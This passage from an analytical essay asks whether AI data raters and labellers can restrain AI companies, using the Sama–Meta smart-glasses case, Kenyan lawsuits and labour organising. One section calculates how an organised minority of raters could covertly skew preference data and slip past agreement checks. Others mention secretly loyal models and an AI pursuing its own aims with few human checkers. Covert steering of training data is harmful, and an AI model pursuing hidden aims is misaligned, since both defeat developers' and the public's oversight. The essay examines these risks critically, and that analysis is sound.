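Even if everyone at one vendor refused, the customer could turn to another. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Customers can switch quickly, as they did in 2025 when they left Scale AI for its competitors.

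To object to a project, a rater also has to recognise it, which is difficult when vendors hide the client's name and split the work into small pieces. Someone who marks when each speaker in a recording starts and stops can't tell whether the work will improve a voice assistant or a system for listening to phone calls.

### Changing the model through one's own judgments

Raters influence models. OpenAI's contractors probably taught InstructGPT to hedge, and Anthropic's crowdworkers taught an early assistant to be evasive. But neither group was trying to resist the company that hired it. Raters who wanted to push a model in a direction its developer didn't want would have to outvote their colleagues.

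Suppose the other raters prefer answer A with probability $p$, while a share $s$ of the workforce always picks B. Answer A then wins a fraction $p(1-s)$ of the comparisons, which falls below half when

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If 95% of the other raters prefer A, the group needs 47% of the workforce to reverse that preference. If only 60% prefer A, it needs 17%. An organised minority can therefore reverse a preference only where opinion was already fairly evenly divided. This kind of resistance is harder in a larger workforce. In a team of 40, like the one behind InstructGPT, 17% is seven people, while in a workforce of 6,000 it is about 1,000, most of them strangers to each other.

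A group of raters who gave wrong verdicts only on a carefully chosen subject could escape routine checks. If the subject came up in 2% of the comparisons, a rater who got every one of those wrong would agree with colleagues at most two percentage points less often. The developer might still notice when it tested the finished model on that subject. Rubrics also leave raters less room to resist. A person who only marks whether an answer gives the legal deadline for returning a deposit has little chance to express an objection to the project.

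Secret steering would be a poor safeguard even if it worked. Raters with bad aims could use it just as easily, and the public couldn't see what they had done or hold them responsible.

### Telling outsiders

A leak needs only one person, so the size of the workforce helps here. If each of $n$ people has a probability $q$ of telling a journalist about a practice, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

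$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.2%, this is 4% for 20 people and 86% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that everyone sees enough to recognise a problem, which companies try to prevent. According to 科技迷M, Mercor's contracts forbid workers to reveal the client's name, even to colleagues. Under one agreement, they can say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models.

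People who label raw material can sometimes see a problem anyway, as happened with Meta's smart glasses.

### Sama and the footage from Meta's glasses

Sama is an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. Its employees labelled videos recorded with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret such footage. These workers knew that Meta was the client. Grace, a Sama employee whose name Arends changed, said that everything except time tracking ran on Meta's software.

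The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into this work on February 27, 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*. Workers told the newspapers about videos of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and about visible bank details. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. But one worker doubted that people in the intimate videos knew they were being recorded.

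Grace told Arends that the work stopped around midnight on the day the story came out, when Meta emptied all the queues that supplied tasks to her and her colleagues. Those in charge then looked for anyone who might have talked, and warned that they would "deal with" whoever they found.

Meta paused its work with Sama the month before the job cuts, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article that draws on the Guardian. On March 31, Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed that it had opened an investigation into the glasses on its own initiative. Meta then ended the contract, and on April 16 Sama announced that it was laying off 1,108 people in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to agree to a solution that would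 save jobs. Oversight Lab said the workers had only six days' warning and were considering legal action.

The companies and the workers explain the end of the contract differently. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards. It also said users' photos and videos were private and people reviewed them only with users' consent. Sama replied that it had consistently met Meta's standards for operations, security and quality, and that nobody had told it of any failure, according to NDTV, which cites the BBC. Grace said Sama had told staff the newspaper investigation was the reason.

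The timing supports the workers' explanation, although Grace's account of Meta's motive is second-hand. Both explanations could also be true. Meta may have decided that a contractor's staff had seriously breached confidentiality, and therefore Meta's standards, by describing users' private videos to journalists. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) mentions speculation about a third motive, that Meta wanted some distance from the place where the alleged privacy violations had occurred.

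### The effect of the disclosure, and its price

A few anonymous workers achieved a good deal by talking, without needing a strike or a union. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* lists a class action, investigations by British and Kenyan regulators, and an advisory from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the lawyers in a US case had later amended their complaint to include bystanders whom users of the glasses had recorded. More than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting an investigation.

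But they didn't get Meta to stop having people review footage, a practice it defended. And many people who may never have spoken to a journalist lost their jobs. Grace had worked for Sama for over ten years and had to start again. Sama offered counselling, but she distrusted the counsellors because she saw them having lunch with senior managers.

Whether or not Meta meant the withdrawal as a punishment, other workers may conclude that talking puts all their colleagues at risk. If that makes each of 1,000 people a tenth as likely to talk, the chance of a leak in the earlier example falls from 86% to 18%. On November 9, TIME (2026) reported that Sama, citing lawsuits, was winding down and liquidating. A vendor that sees this has another reason to stop its staff from talking and to keep its clients satisfied.

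The problem in this case was also unusually visible, since anyone who watches a stranger undress can see what is wrong. But a rater who compares two chatbot answers learns very little about the developer's plans. Davidson and colleagues worry about models with secret loyalties, built to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. A few insiders could probably do the suspicious part of such training themselves and leave ordinary comparisons to the raters. A large workforce is therefore a better safeguard against abuses in the training material than against a purpose hidden in the model.

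### Courts and worker organisations

Workers can also pressure companies by suing them. Much of the Kenyan litigation comes from content moderators, who review posts on Facebook and similar sites. They aren't raters, but their cases raise the question of whether a large company is legally responsible for workers it uses through a contractor.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in May 2022 over working conditions at Sama. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled against Meta in September 2024. Some workers in the wider dispute claim they lost their jobs after trying to organise a union and then couldn't get similar work with the next contractor, according to Radio Generation's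 *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*.

Politicians may undo much of what the moderators gained. In December 2024 President William Ruto told representatives of Sama that the government had changed the law and nobody could take them to court again. In August 2026 parliament approved amendments that make an outsourcing company liable for workers' claims even if another company benefits from the work. According to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), the amendments don't help Sama but in effect free Meta and other clients from liability. The only company future claimants can sue could then be small or, like Sama, in liquidation.

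The cases are also slow. On October 19, 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued, the court in Nairobi was still hearing the claims of 184 former moderators, who accuse Meta and its contractors of union-busting, among other things. In a separate case, one worker accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who doesn't comply (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

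Raters have legal options. Scale AI made a real concession in its settlement with its contractors, but it concerned their employment status and working conditions. In Europe, an Austrian organisation has announced five more lawsuits against Scale, two in Austria and one each in France, the Netherlands and Italy. It accuses Scale's platform Outlier of putting trackers on workers' devices and forcing them through intrusive biometric checks, according to Mediafax's *Compania Scale AI este acuzată de colectarea ilegală a datelor*. Such cases can make it more expensive to treat raters badly. They don't give raters a say in what a model is for, although better protected workers would find it easier to object.

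Worker organisations try to win that protection in advance. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, argues that workers would have better pay and more protection from harmful material if companies like Meta employed them directly. Techworker Community Africa, a group in Nairobi, organises data and platform workers across the continent. In the United States, AWU-CWA supports the contractors who rate Google's search results. One contractor, Kirn Gill II, said companies treat the people behind these systems as "little more than employee ID numbers".

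AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to act together and bargain without fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. This demand matters more for restraining companies than a pay rise would, because raters can hardly agree to refuse work they can't discuss with each other.

### Experts who are hard to replace

A project that needs rare knowledge should be easier for raters to stop by refusing to work on it. Suppose it needs 20 specialists and the vendors can find only 40 who qualify. If 25 of the 40 refuse, the project is five people short. If the vendors can find 2,000 and the same share refuse, 750 remain and the project goes ahead. A cardiologist with a hospital job also risks less by refusing than someone who rates answers to pay the rent, and may be able to cite a professional code.

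Many of the experts in Dzieza's article, even the award-winning film-makers, had no such advantage, because Mercor could easily find more people like them. Prestige doesn't give a person leverage if many equally qualified people need the money. The experts with the most power are probably those who know something few others do, have another income and can see what their contribution is for.

Experts who want to restrain a company by refusing work would have to refuse early, because once a physician has written a rubric, an AI judge can apply it to millions of answers and the physician can't take it back. Experts have repeated chances to refuse if the company needs new tasks from them every few months, but a company that already has a large stock of rubrics can wait out a refusal.

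### Dependence on a few staff and suppliers

AI feedback replaces most raters, but the company still needs people to write the principles, choose the judge model, run the training and check the results. It may also rent the judge model or the computers from another company, which can cut off the service. Each of these people and suppliers has more power than any single rater. An engineer who sees the whole training process can tell what a model is for, and a staffing vendor can't replace that engineer overnight.

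A small team is easier to control in other respects. Leaders can select its members for loyalty and pay them well, and there are fewer potential whistleblowers. For 20 people to be as likely to produce a leak as the 1,000 raters in the earlier example, each would need a nearly 10% chance of leaking, compared with 0.2% for a rater. Some of this difference may be realistic because insiders know much more, but 10% is high for people whose careers depend on the company.

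Davidson and colleagues' argument applies to this team too, because AI could eventually do its work. Claude agents already did some of that work in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, though people still chose the goals and the tests. A leader who wanted to be independent of staff would have to replace those people too.

Such a leader would then depend on the AI and, with few people left to inspect it, might not notice that it was making serious mistakes or pursuing aims of its own. This gives even a selfish leader some reason to keep human checkers, but they could be a small, loyal group. To restrain the leader, at least some people with access to the training would have to answer to someone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards of this general kind, including audits for secret loyalties and rules against using AI to help with a coup. Outside auditors could restrain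 the leader more than thousands of raters who each see one task at a time.

### Evidence of a successful refusal

The best evidence that raters can restrain a company would be cases where their refusal changed or stopped a training project. A useful account would include what they objected to, how many refused, how long the vendor took to replace them and whether the customer moved the work elsewhere. The Sama case is different because the workers disclosed a practice and the customer then withdrew.

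To show that raters stopped a project by refusing to work on it, researchers would need messages from the time in which managers discussed the refusal and decided what to do. The cancellation alone wouldn't be enough, since customers often cancel for their own reasons. Researchers would also have to follow the customer for several months, in case another vendor quietly finished the job.

Successful refusals may be hard to find even if they happen. A company that drops a project after complaints has little reason to announce it, and confidentiality agreements discourage workers from doing so. The lawsuits against vendors could reveal some refusals, because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. A settlement before trial, like Scale's, can leave those messages private.
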